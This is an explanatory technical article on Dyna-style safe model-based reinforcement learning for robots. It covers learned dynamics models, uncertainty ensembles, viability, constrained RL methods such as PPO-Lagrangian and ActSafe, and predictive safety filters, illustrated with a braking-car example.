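# Dyna-style safety-augmented reinforcement learning: safe behaviour while an agent learns under model uncertainty

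## How an agent learns from a model, and what counts as safe

Dyna-style safety-augmented reinforcement learning trains a controller, such as the software that balances a walking robot, so that it seldom fails while it is learning. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and on a physical machine some errors cause damage. These methods therefore fit a predictive model to recorded data, train the controller in that model, and use a measure of where the model lacks data to decide which actions to allow on the real machine. The name comes from Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm that researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany first posted in April 2026, which in turn takes its name from Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton introduced around 1990.

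### States, actions and return

Researchers call the learner an agent, and everything it acts on the environment. Take a car driving towards a wall. At each time step the agent observes a *state*, here the car's speed and its distance from the wall, and chooses an *action*, here how hard to brake or accelerate. The car moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

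$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_{t+1}\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps a little over a third of its weight. The effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which here is 100.

The agent does not know the environment's dynamics $p$, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. Model-free methods do not estimate $p$. They adjust the policy directly from experienced rewards, which takes a great many real steps. Model-based methods learn an approximation $\hat p$ and do much of their trial and error in it, which can greatly reduce the number of real steps needed on hardware. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mini Wheelbot, an unstable one-wheeled robot whose learned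 racing policy beat a conventional predictive controller after 11 minutes of real driving. The rest of its practice took place in a learned model on a computing cluster.

### The Dyna loop

Dyna interleaves real and imagined experience. Modern versions differ in detail but share one cycle:

1. The agent acts in the real environment under its current policy.
2. The program records the transition: state, action, reward, next state.
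3. A learning algorithm fits $\hat p$ to all the transitions recorded so far.
4. Starting from a recorded state, the program lets the policy choose an action, draws the next state from $\hat p$, and repeats this for some number of steps. Such an imagined sequence is a *rollout*.
5. A model-free algorithm updates the policy on the imagined transitions, usually mixed with real ones, and the cycle starts again.

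In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tried an early form of this on a 6-by-9 grid maze, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. For each real step, the program added 0, 10 or 100 imagined ones. With 100, the agent generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. With none, it learned only the last move before the goal on its first trip, because no other move had led to a reward. Imagined steps spread the goal's value backwards through the maze, so halfway through its second trip the agent already had sensible moves for much of the grid.

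Sutton also changed the maze during learning, which made the agent's model wrong. When he blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, one version of Dyna received almost no further reward, while two others found the new route after about 800 steps. When he opened a shortcut instead, only one version discovered it. That version gave each action a bonus proportional to the square root of the time since the agent had last tried it, which drew the agent towards whatever was uncertain. In a maze, a bad guess wastes a few steps. The safety methods turn the bonus into a penalty to keep the agent away from places where the model lacks data, but they then need another way to learn about those places. A companion article of 1991, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes learned world models as "ofttimes incorrect".

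*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a deep-learning version of the loop, called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). It replaces Sutton's tables with neural networks and updates the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm that trains a policy together with a "critic" that estimates returns. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. Imagined data usually outnumber real data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a ratio of roughly 5 to 20 imagined transitions per real one once the model has become reliable, with the real transitions helping to counter the model's bias.

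The main design choice in MBPO is to keep rollouts short. Each one branches off from a state in the real data and runs for $k$ steps, so many short rollouts replace a few long ones from the start of the task. This limits compounding errors, since each prediction after the first starts from the previous one, including its mistakes. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Janner and colleagues got the best results by letting $k$ grow from 1 to 15 during training, but a fixed $k$ of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively. In *When to Trust Your Data*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) saw the same effect on a pendulum task, where the agent needed more real interaction to reach the same reward with ten-step rollouts than with one-step rollouts.

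Janner and colleagues first derived a bound on the gap between imagined and real returns. Taken literally, it makes $k = 0$ the best rollout length, which means not using the model at all. They instead justified using the model with measurements. Its error grew as the policy moved away from the recorded data, but more slowly when the model had been trained on more data.

MBPO's later record is mixed. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) confirmed that it beats SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the benchmark suite that established its reputation. On the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine, MBPO did no better than a random policy in seven of fifteen tasks, and removing the imagined data let the learner improve immediately. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced the failure to two faults in how MBPO fits its model. First,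 the networks predict next state and reward together, and because the two have different scales, the networks fit the reward poorly and predicted rewards near zero. Imagined data made up 95% of the critic's training data, so the critic learned to expect almost no reward. Second, the networks predicted the change in state instead of the next state itself, which inflated their variance. With both faults fixed, MBPO beat SAC in five of the seven tasks.

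In the same study, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested two MBPO variants that reject or penalise uncertain imagined data, on a task in which a simulated humanoid has to stand up. Both performed at the level of a random policy until they were given the same repair. This matters for safety because it suggests, though from a single task, that an uncertainty measure cannot compensate for a badly fitted model.

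### Model exploitation

Suppose the car's records contain only gentle braking, and the model extrapolates that full braking stops the car within 5 m. A policy that races to within 5 m of the wall and then brakes hard will get an excellent return in the model and crash in reality. This is called *model exploitation*. It happens because an optimiser searches for the highest predicted return, so it is more likely to choose policies whose returns the model overestimates. *RENEW* (2026), a study on repairing such errors with preference data, calls model exploitation the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning.

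*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the idea into a definition. A model and an environment form an exploitable pair if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order, so that the model favours $\pi$ and the environment favours $\pi'$. The paper proves that on any reasonably rich set of policies every imperfect model has this defect, apart from degenerate cases in which the model ranks all policies correctly anyway or in which one side gives every policy the same value. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and the reversals may be tiny. A more practical result therefore tolerates reversals up to a size $\varepsilon$ and asks how far ahead one can then plan. With rewards between 0 and 1, the longest effective horizon that rules out larger reversals is

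$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/d}}{2}$$

where $d$ is the model's worst error over all states and actions, measured as the total variation distance between predicted and true next-state distributions (0 for a perfect prediction, 1 for a completely wrong one). For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $d = 0.01$ the horizon comes to 11 steps. A model ten times as accurate extends it only to about 33.

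This is a worst case, and results in practice can be better. Janner and colleagues found that a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the environment. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns, whereas a policy that exploited the model's errors would lead it to overestimate them. They attributed this to the short rollouts. Short rollouts are not enough for safety, because a crash may come many steps after the action that made it unavoidable, and a one-step rollout will not reach it.

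The alternative is to restrict where the model is used without limiting the length of the rollouts. Frauenknecht and colleagues give a bound in which the gap between imagined and real returns depends on the horizon and on the worst model error inside the region the rollouts visit. If the model is accurate throughout that region, rollouts can be longer. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) built a variant of MBPO around this idea, which is also one of the two variants that failed the humanoid task before the repair. Nobody can measure the model's error directly without knowing $p$, so the methods need a proxy for it.

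### Two kinds of uncertainty

A car that brakes exactly the same way twice on loose gravel will stop at two different points. This randomness is called *aleatoric* uncertainty, and more data can't remove it because it is part of the environment. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data. If the car has never driven on ice, the model's predictions for ice are guesses, and a few trials on ice would improve them. A controller should handle the two differently. It can only leave a safety margin for the gravel, but it can avoid the ice for now and perhaps learn about it later.

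A *probabilistic ensemble* is the usual tool for telling aleatoric uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty. It is a group of neural networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the next state, and each trains on its own random resample of the recorded data. The predicted variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, while disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty, because they fit the same pattern where data are plentiful but can differ where data are missing. For example, five networks might predict the car's deceleration under full braking. On dry asphalt, with thousands of examples, they might all predict close to 5 m/s² with a small variance. On gravel, they might all predict 4 m/s² with a large variance. On ice, where data are scarce, their means might range from 1 to 6 m/s².

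The separation is less clear in practice. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's humanoid task is deterministic, so a perfect model would predict no variance, but the networks predicted a lot. A network trained on sparse or conflicting data can predict noise that isn't there.

The methods use the ensemble to derive a *certain set*, which contains all combinations of state and action whose epistemic uncertainty is below a chosen threshold. For example, if a car has only ever braked gently, gentle braking may fall inside the set and full braking outside it, even at the same speed on the same road. The set normally grows as the agent gathers data. Treating the model as accurate inside the set assumes that the networks have enough capacity to represent the true dynamics, as Frauenknecht and colleagues state. Networks that all lack this capacity could make similar predictions and still be wrong.

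### Failed, safe and viable states

Researchers in this field use the word "safe" in different ways. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, note that some use it for what others call "viable", and they adopt terms from viability theory. An engineer first specifies the *failure set*, the states the agent must never enter, such as those in which a robot is lying on the ground. Every other state is *safe*. This definition is simple but a poor guide to action, because a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery still counts as safe until it hits the ground.

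The more useful notion is viability. A state $s$ is *viable* if some policy can keep the system out of the failure set for the next $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\exists\,\pi:\quad \mathbb{P}_\pi\left[S_t \text{ is safe for all } t \le T \mid S_0 = s\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a small failure probability that the designer accepts. The horizon is finite because the noise in the environment is unbounded, so nobody can guarantee safety forever.

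The car shows how a state can be safe but not viable. It travels at 10 m/s, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, so $10^2/(2\times 5) = 10$ m. At 8 m from the wall, the car counts as safe because it has not hit anything, but even with full braking it will hit the wall about 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s, so its state is not viable. If the controller makes 20 decisions a second, the collision is about 22 steps away, and the one-step rollouts that work well in MBPO would not reach it.

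Now suppose the agent knows only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s². The stopping distance then lies between 8.3 m and 12.5 m. If the car starts braking less than 8.3 m from the wall, it will hit the wall even with the strongest brakes in that range, while from 12.5 m or more it can always stop. Between those distances, whether it can stop depends on the actual braking strength, which the agent does not know. A cautious controller therefore has to treat the whole range as forbidden and start braking no later than 12.5 m from the wall.

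Whether the agent can relax that caution depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the range reflects missing data, the agent can test its brakes far from any wall, learn that they deliver 5 m/s², and then allow 2.5 m less for stopping. If the range reflects a surface that changes from one stop to the next, testing will not narrow it, and the agent needs the full 12.5 m every time to be sure of stopping. An agent that mistakes this noise for missing data will keep waiting for an improvement that never comes. If it instead mistakes missing data for noise, it will plan with a range of outcomes that nobody has checked.

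### Safety filters

A *safety filter* puts viability to work. The *control policy*, the one that pursues the reward, proposes an action. If the action is permissible the filter passes it on unchanged, and otherwise it substitutes the nearest permissible one:

$$\min_{a}\ \lVert a-\pi(s)\rVert \quad \text{subject to } a \text{ being permissible in } s$$

Suppose the car, which can brake at a known 5 m/s², is 10.3 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s when the control policy selects coasting. After one twentieth of a second of coasting, the car would be 9.8 m from the wall and still moving at 10 m/s, a state that is no longer viable. The filter therefore replaces coasting with the mildest braking that preserves viability, about 2 m/s² for this step, and repeats the check at the next step. A filter that checked only whether the next state was a failure would let the car coast until it was half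 a metre from the wall.

The design leaves the control policy free to pursue its task and assigns safety to a single component. The hard part is then defining "permissible". For a car with known brakes, school physics is enough. For a walking robot with 17 state variables and feet that strike the ground, engineers would need either detailed knowledge of the mechanics or a way to learn the boundary from data without repeatedly crossing it.

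How much that matters depends on when safety has to hold. *Deployment safety* concerns the finished agent. A method can achieve it even if the agent crashes thousands of times in training, which is acceptable if every crash happens in a simulator. *Training-time safety* means avoiding failures while the agent is still learning, and a robot needs it when there is no accurate simulator. It is also harder to achieve. According to Eisele and colleagues' survey of earlier work, methods that provide only deployment safety often need little prior knowledge, while methods for training-time safety typically assume known or stable dynamics, or a safe controller built in advance.

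Researchers have taken three approaches to the problem. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps expected harm under a limit and uses no filter. Predictive filters check each proposed action by planning ahead from it. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents one such filter, UPSi. Dyna-SAuR instead trains its filter inside the learned model. UPSi and Dyna-SAuR both depend on whether the ensemble's uncertainty shows where the model is wrong. A filter also changes the data the control policy learns from, which may slow or distort exploration. Most tests so far have used a handful of simulated machines, on which the approaches differ widely in how often they fail.

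## Keeping expected harm under a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning suits tasks where some harm is acceptable. For example, a warehouse robot that occasionally brushes against a shelf does a little damage, which its owner may accept in exchange for faster deliveries. The engineer scores harm separately from reward and limits how much harm the agent may cause on average per episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

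In its simplest form, the approach needs only a signal that counts harm and a number for the limit. The engineer doesn't have to know the machine's mechanics or supply a safe controller. The approach also uses the same neural networks as ordinary reinforcement learning, so it scales to robots with many joints and to camera images.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gives two reasons to limit harm rather than subtract it from the reward. First, an engineer cannot tell beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not limit the harm done while the agent learns. With a limit, the engineer specifies the requirement directly. A separate cost function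 may also carry over between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is assembling. Critics object that somebody still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong. Ray and colleagues answer that engineers can learn costs from human data, as they already do with rewards.

### A price on harm

The formal version is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At every step the environment returns a cost $c$ alongside the reward, for example 1 if the robot touches something fragile and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy that solves

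$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return, $T$ the number of steps in an episode and $d$ the budget.

A common way to enforce the limit is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number $\lambda$ that acts as a price on harm:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

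If a policy exceeds the budget, the inner minimisation can increase $\lambda$ without limit, so the policy's objective falls without limit. If the policy stays below the budget, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$ and the objective depends only on the reward.

PPO-Lagrangian applies this to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. It adjusts the policy to increase the combined objective and the multiplier $\lambda$ to decrease it. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent's latest episodes cost 40 on average. With a step size of 0.02, $\lambda$ rises by 0.3, say from 1 to 1.3, and each unit of cost now cancels 1.3 units of reward. $\lambda$ keeps rising until the average cost drops below 25, then falls, so the algorithm finds a penalty that the engineer could not have chosen in advance.

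But the penalty for harm increases only after the agent has exceeded the limit. It also tends to overshoot, so harm swings above and below the limit during training.

Ray and colleagues tested the method on the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym, a benchmark they built, in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. By the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian's excess over the cost limit was less than 3% of plain PPO's, and its return was 24% of plain PPO's. Over all of training, it incurred costs at about a quarter of plain PPO's rate. Some of those costs were within the limit, but a model-free agent has to cause harm to learn about it. In Eisele and colleagues' tests, PPO-Lagrangian failed at least a hundred times as often during training as Dyna-SAuR.

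### Penalising imagined failures

A learned model lets the agent make some of its mistakes in simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) added a penalty for failure to MBPO. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), is therefore an early Dyna-style safety method. They returned to putting the penalty in the reward, but calculated how large it has to be.

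In this scheme, an agent that enters a failure state stays there and receives a reward of $-C$ at every later step, which amounts to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$ on entry. The calculation assumes that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within $H^*$ steps. For example, a car that has a top speed of 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs at most 2 seconds to stop, or 40 steps at 20 decisions a second. If it can no longer avoid a wall, it will hit it within 40 steps, so $H^* = 40$.

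Now compare the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. After an unsafe action the agent can at most collect the highest reward, $r_{\max}$, for $H^*$ steps and then $-C$ forever. After a safe action it can stay safe and receive at least the lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, at every step. Both totals contain the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels, so the safe action is always better if

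$$(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max}-\gamma^{H^*}C<r_{\min},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad C>\gamma^{-H^*}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})-r_{\max}$$

For the car, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ has to exceed 0.49, equivalent to a one-off penalty of about 49. If failures took 400 steps to happen, the one-off penalty would be about 5,500. The penalty grows exponentially with the delay because the agent collects rewards in the meantime and discounting reduces the weight of the later failure. SMBPO estimates the minimum and maximum rewards from its data and updates $C$ as it learns. When Thomas and colleagues fixed $C$ by hand instead, larger values led to fewer failures but slower learning.

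The argument so far assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics. Thomas and colleagues extend it to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The agent values each action by the worst state in its set. If the model is calibrated and some action's worst-case value is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest worst-case value is certain to be safe. Far from the recorded data, however, the sets may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold.

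SMBPO, the algorithm tested, departs from this theory by averaging over the members of a probabilistic ensemble instead of taking the worst one. Taking the worst one worked less well, probably because it was too conservative and hampered exploration. The proof also covers only deterministic dynamics. On four simulated robots (Hopper, Ant, a humanoid and a two-legged "cheetah" that must not touch the ground with its head), SMBPO matched or beat the returns of several model-free safety methods, including one that used a Lagrange multiplier, with a fraction of their failures. SMBPO's rollouts were 10 steps long, short enough to limit compounding errors but too short for the car in the example.

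### ActSafe

SMBPO does not deliberately explore where its model is uncertain. An agent that only avoids those places may never discover that a better policy is safe. ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to estimate costs pessimistically and to estimate optimistically how much it can learn.

In the car example, the brakes deliver somewhere between 4 and 6 m/s². Under pessimism, a policy must stay within the budget even with the weakest brakes in that range. Among the policies that pass, ActSafe picks the one that should take the car through the situations where the model is most uncertain, such as hard braking far from the wall. As the new data narrow the range, the car may brake later, and policies that ActSafe had ruled out become available.

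In general, the agent keeps a set $\mathcal{Q}_n$ of all dynamics that are plausible after $n$ episodes. These lie within a certain multiple of the model's epistemic uncertainty $\sigma$ around its mean prediction. During exploration it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{\tilde p\in\mathcal{Q}_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tilde p}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\tilde p'\in\mathcal{Q}_n}J_c(\pi,\tilde p')\le d$$

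In the first part of training, the agent ignores the task reward and uses uncertainty as the reward. To estimate this reward, it assumes the plausible dynamics that would lead to the most uncertain states, but for the constraint it assumes those that would cause the most harm. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the task reward and keeps the constraint.

As and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this method is safe under several assumptions. The noise must be Gaussian, with the same variance everywhere. Small changes in state or action must have only limited effects on the next state and on the cost. The dynamics must be smooth in a specific sense that ensures a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction) yields valid error bounds. The agent must also start with at least one policy that already meets the budget, because without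 prior knowledge the first episode could not be safe.

The theorem is then that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within $d$ in every episode, including during exploration. The proof relies mainly on the plausible set probably containing the true dynamics. When it does, the true expected cost is no higher than the worst expected cost over the set, so keeping the worst cost within $d$ also keeps the true cost within $d$.

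The theorem also guarantees that, after enough exploration, the agent finds a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best it can reach by expanding step by step from the initial safe policies. A better policy may exist that no sequence of safe steps can reach. The number of episodes the proof requires grows at least as fast as $T^6/\varepsilon^2$. For episodes of 1,000 steps, $T^6$ alone is $10^{18}$, so the result shows only what is possible in principle and can't be used to estimate training time.

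The experiments with Gaussian processes followed the theory fairly closely. On two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. A version that trusted the model's mean prediction did incur costs, as did OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

Gaussian processes do not scale well to camera images, so As and colleagues handled images with an ensemble of neural networks that predict a compressed version of the scene. Searching all plausible dynamics for the worst case is also impractical at this size, so they added a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement to the cost of every step. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already derived an upper bound on true cost from the predicted cost plus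 an uncertainty penalty. That method adjusts the penalty's weight during training, while As and colleagues set it by hand, so the theorem does not strictly cover their large experiments.

These experiments took place in Safety Gym, with a harm limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. For the first 200,000 steps, the agent collected data without having to be safe. That was less than 5% of the total data, but a real machine would need supervision or a protected place for those roughly 200 episodes. Afterwards, ActSafe broke the limit far less than the three methods it was compared with, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. On harder versions of the tasks, where the agent receives almost no reward until it reaches the goal, ActSafe clearly beat an agent that pursued only the task reward, and it exceeded the limit once.

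On a cart-pole task with a rare reward, the constraint even reduced the exploration needed. ActSafe solved the task after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute this to the smaller region that a safe agent has to explore.

ActSafe uses a log barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the policy approaches the limit from the safe side. A Lagrange multiplier instead raises the penalty once the policy has crossed the limit. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with a Lagrangian method, the agent no longer kept to the budget throughout training, even with the same initial data.

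ActSafe still has two weaknesses. Its image version relies on disagreement between models of a compressed scene, and how well such disagreement tracks real errors is "largely unexplored", according to *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026). ActSafe also ignores its task while it explores, so it may perform the task arbitrarily badly during that time.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addressed the second weakness with a successor, SOOPER, which pursues reward and information together. It starts from a cautious policy known to be safe and tracks the cost within each episode. Before every action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes this action and then hands over to the cautious policy. If the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6, an action with an estimated future cost of 3 goes ahead,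 while an estimate of 5 makes the cautious policy take over, though the actual rule also discounts later costs. In the learned model, imagined episodes end when the cautious policy takes over, so the agent learns to avoid takeovers whenever it can get more reward without them. In five separate runs on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the budget throughout.

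### A second limit, on uncertainty

ActSafe counts predicted harm and uncertainty against the same budget. A route with no predicted harm can therefore use up the whole budget on uncertainty, and a route through familiar hazards can use it up on harm. A 2026 method, Model-based Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning (MUARL), penalises the two separately. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a planner that samples many action sequences in a learned model and scores them with two Lagrange multipliers, one for predicted cost and one for model uncertainty. In schematic form, the score of a sequence is

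$$\text{reward}-\lambda_1\,(\text{predicted cost}-d)-\lambda_2\,(\text{uncertainty}-u)$$

where $u$ is the tolerated uncertainty. Both multipliers adapt during training. If the agent keeps straying into unfamiliar territory without causing harm, $\lambda_2$ can rise while $\lambda_1$ stays low.

The planner follows *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), which had already built Lagrangian methods into planning with a learned model. MUARL adds the uncertainty term and estimates it with a single network instead of an ensemble. Through evidential deep learning, the network predicts both the next state and how well the data support that prediction, which gives aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one pass. In a simulated car task, this method recognised unfamiliar situations markedly better than an ensemble did. On navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, MUARL met the constraints more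 often and with lower total cost than the model-free and model-based methods it was compared with.

A limit on uncertainty helps only if the uncertain states are also the dangerous ones. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports a control task in which uncertainty penalties raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. A model can also be too inaccurate to plan with. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) addresses this by switching between the planner and a policy trained under constraints. It also adjusts the safety threshold as the agent learns, because a fixed threshold proved limiting.

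### What an average permits

The main objection to budgets is that they permit failures, which add up over many episodes. A limit of 0.01 expected failures per episode allows about 10 failures in 1,000 episodes. If episodes are independent and each has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of completing all 1,000 without a failure is about 1 in 23,000. That may be acceptable when a failure means a dented shelf, but Eisele and colleagues point out that a single violation can be catastrophic in applications such as collision avoidance.

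An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed across episodes. An agent can meet the Safety Gym budget of 25 by spending 39 episodes without touching anything and all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside a hazard, since its average is then exactly 25.

Setting the limit on expected harm to zero would rule out all harm, because harm is never negative, but there may be no policy that meets this limit when noise is unbounded. A Lagrange multiplier would then never fall, and the weight on harm would grow until it dominated the agent's objective.

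The pessimistic methods keep expected harm under the limit in every plausible model, which is stricter than limiting the average across models. Suppose three plausible models predict 0.002, 0.004 and 0.03 failures per episode for the same policy. Their mean is 0.012, so the policy would pass a limit of 0.015 if the agent used the mean. ActSafe would reject it because the third model's prediction is over the limit. Its guarantee also covers all training episodes together, whereas PPO-Lagrangian only steers towards the limit. Pessimism protects against the agent's uncertainty about which model is right, but failures can still happen by chance. If every plausible model predicts that loose gravel makes one stop in a hundred fail, the policy passes a limit of 0.01 and the car will hit the wall about ten times in 1,000 episodes.

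SOOPER's running tally gives slightly more protection, because harm early in an episode leaves less budget for the rest. This can stop small harms from piling up, but it comes too late if the first failure is catastrophic. Wendl and colleagues list high-probability constraints on particular states as future work.

Other constraints apply specifically to the worst cases. Ray and colleagues mention limiting the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. In the 40-episode example, the worst 5% are two episodes with an average cost of 500, so a limit of 25 on that average would rule the agent out. This kind of constraint helps when harms vary in size. When an episode either fails or doesn't (a cost of 1 or 0), it is equivalent to a stricter limit on the failure rate. Keeping the average over the worst 5% below 0.01 means keeping the failure rate below 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000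 episodes. Whatever the limit, an agent that can get more reward by taking more risk has an incentive to take as much risk as the limit allows.

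## Checking each action by predicting what could follow

Some machines, such as a drone that flies over a crowd, should never crash, even if their average harm is low. A safety filter suits these machines better than a limit on expected harm, because it checks every action before the machine carries it out.

The check also works with any policy. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, point out that methods that build safety into a policy tie safety to that policy, and so perhaps to a single task. A filter needs only the proposed action, so the policy can change after every episode. A human can also propose the actions, as when the filter overrules a student driver. Wabersich and Zeilinger add that keeping a system safe is generally easier than controlling it well, which is a reason to solve the two problems separately.

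Judging an action requires knowing which states are viable. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes the largest set of such states in advance, but *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that it scales poorly with the number of state variables. Control barrier functions describe a set that may be smaller, but checking an action against it takes much less computation. Predictive safety filters show that a state is viable by finding a plan that keeps the system safe from there. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that this removes the need to construct a large safe set beforehand.

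### The predictive safety filter

At every time step, the filter goes through the same routine:

1. The control policy proposes an action $a$ in the current state $s$.
2. An optimiser searches for a plan of $N$ actions, $u_0$ to $u_{N-1}$, whose first action is as close as possible to $a$.
3. A model predicts the states that the plan leads to. All of these states and all of the planned actions must satisfy the constraints.
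4. The last predicted state must lie in the *terminal set*, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
5. The machine carries out $u_0$, and the routine starts again from the state it has actually reached.

If the model is exact, the optimiser solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert a-u_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_n\in\mathbb S,\quad u_n\in\mathbb A,\quad s_N\in\mathbb T$$

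where $\mathbb S$ contains the states that satisfy the constraints, $\mathbb A$ the available actions and $\mathbb T$ the terminal set. An action is permissible if some valid plan begins with it.

For the car that brakes at 5 m/s² and makes 20 decisions a second, the terminal set could consist of all states in which it stands still in front of the wall, since holding the brake keeps it there. The car needs 40 steps to stop from 10 m/s, so the plan has to be at least that long. A 10-step plan can slow the car by at most 2.5 m/s. The filter would then have to keep the car at or below 2.5 m/s even on an empty road, because at any higher speed no 10-step plan could end in the terminal set.

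The machine normally carries out only the first action of each plan, and the rest serve as a backup. If the optimiser found a plan one step ago but finds none now, the filter can use the remaining $N-1$ actions of the old plan, which lead to the terminal set. If those run out before the optimiser finds a new plan, the terminal controller takes over. With an exact model, a single valid plan at the start is therefore enough to keep the system safe from then on.

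A learned model is never exact, so Wabersich and Zeilinger make the constraints tighter the further ahead the plan looks. In the first step the plan may go right up to a limit, but later states must keep a growing distance from it. After $i$ steps, this distance, as a fraction of the limit, is

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the margin for the first predicted step and $\rho$ describes how quickly feedback could correct a deviation (the closer to 0, the quicker). With the values they chose for a pendulum, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the margin reaches 38% at the end of a 20-step plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the filter keeps the system safe with a chosen probability if the model's error is small enough for the margin. To make sure that it is, they allow plans only through states and actions where the model is confident.

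In a simulated test, a pendulum had to swing up from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185°. The initial data covered only the region around the hanging position. The agent succeeded after eight episodes, or 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit, whereas the same learning policy broke the limits without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

### From Gaussian processes to ensembles

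Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, had already shown how to plan safely with a Gaussian process. Their method, SafeMPC, chooses actions itself instead of filtering a policy's actions, but every plan must likewise lead back to a safe region. SafeMPC surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the true state. It uses ellipsoids because a linear map turns one ellipsoid into another, and a simple formula is enough to check whether an ellipsoid satisfies linear constraints. At each step, SafeMPC enlarges the ellipsoid to cover the model's uncertainty and the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics as linear.

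Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true trajectory stays inside all the ellipsoids at once. The proof relies on the same kind of smoothness assumption as ActSafe's. If there is also a backup controller that works inside the safe region, the system satisfies its constraints at all times with the same probability.

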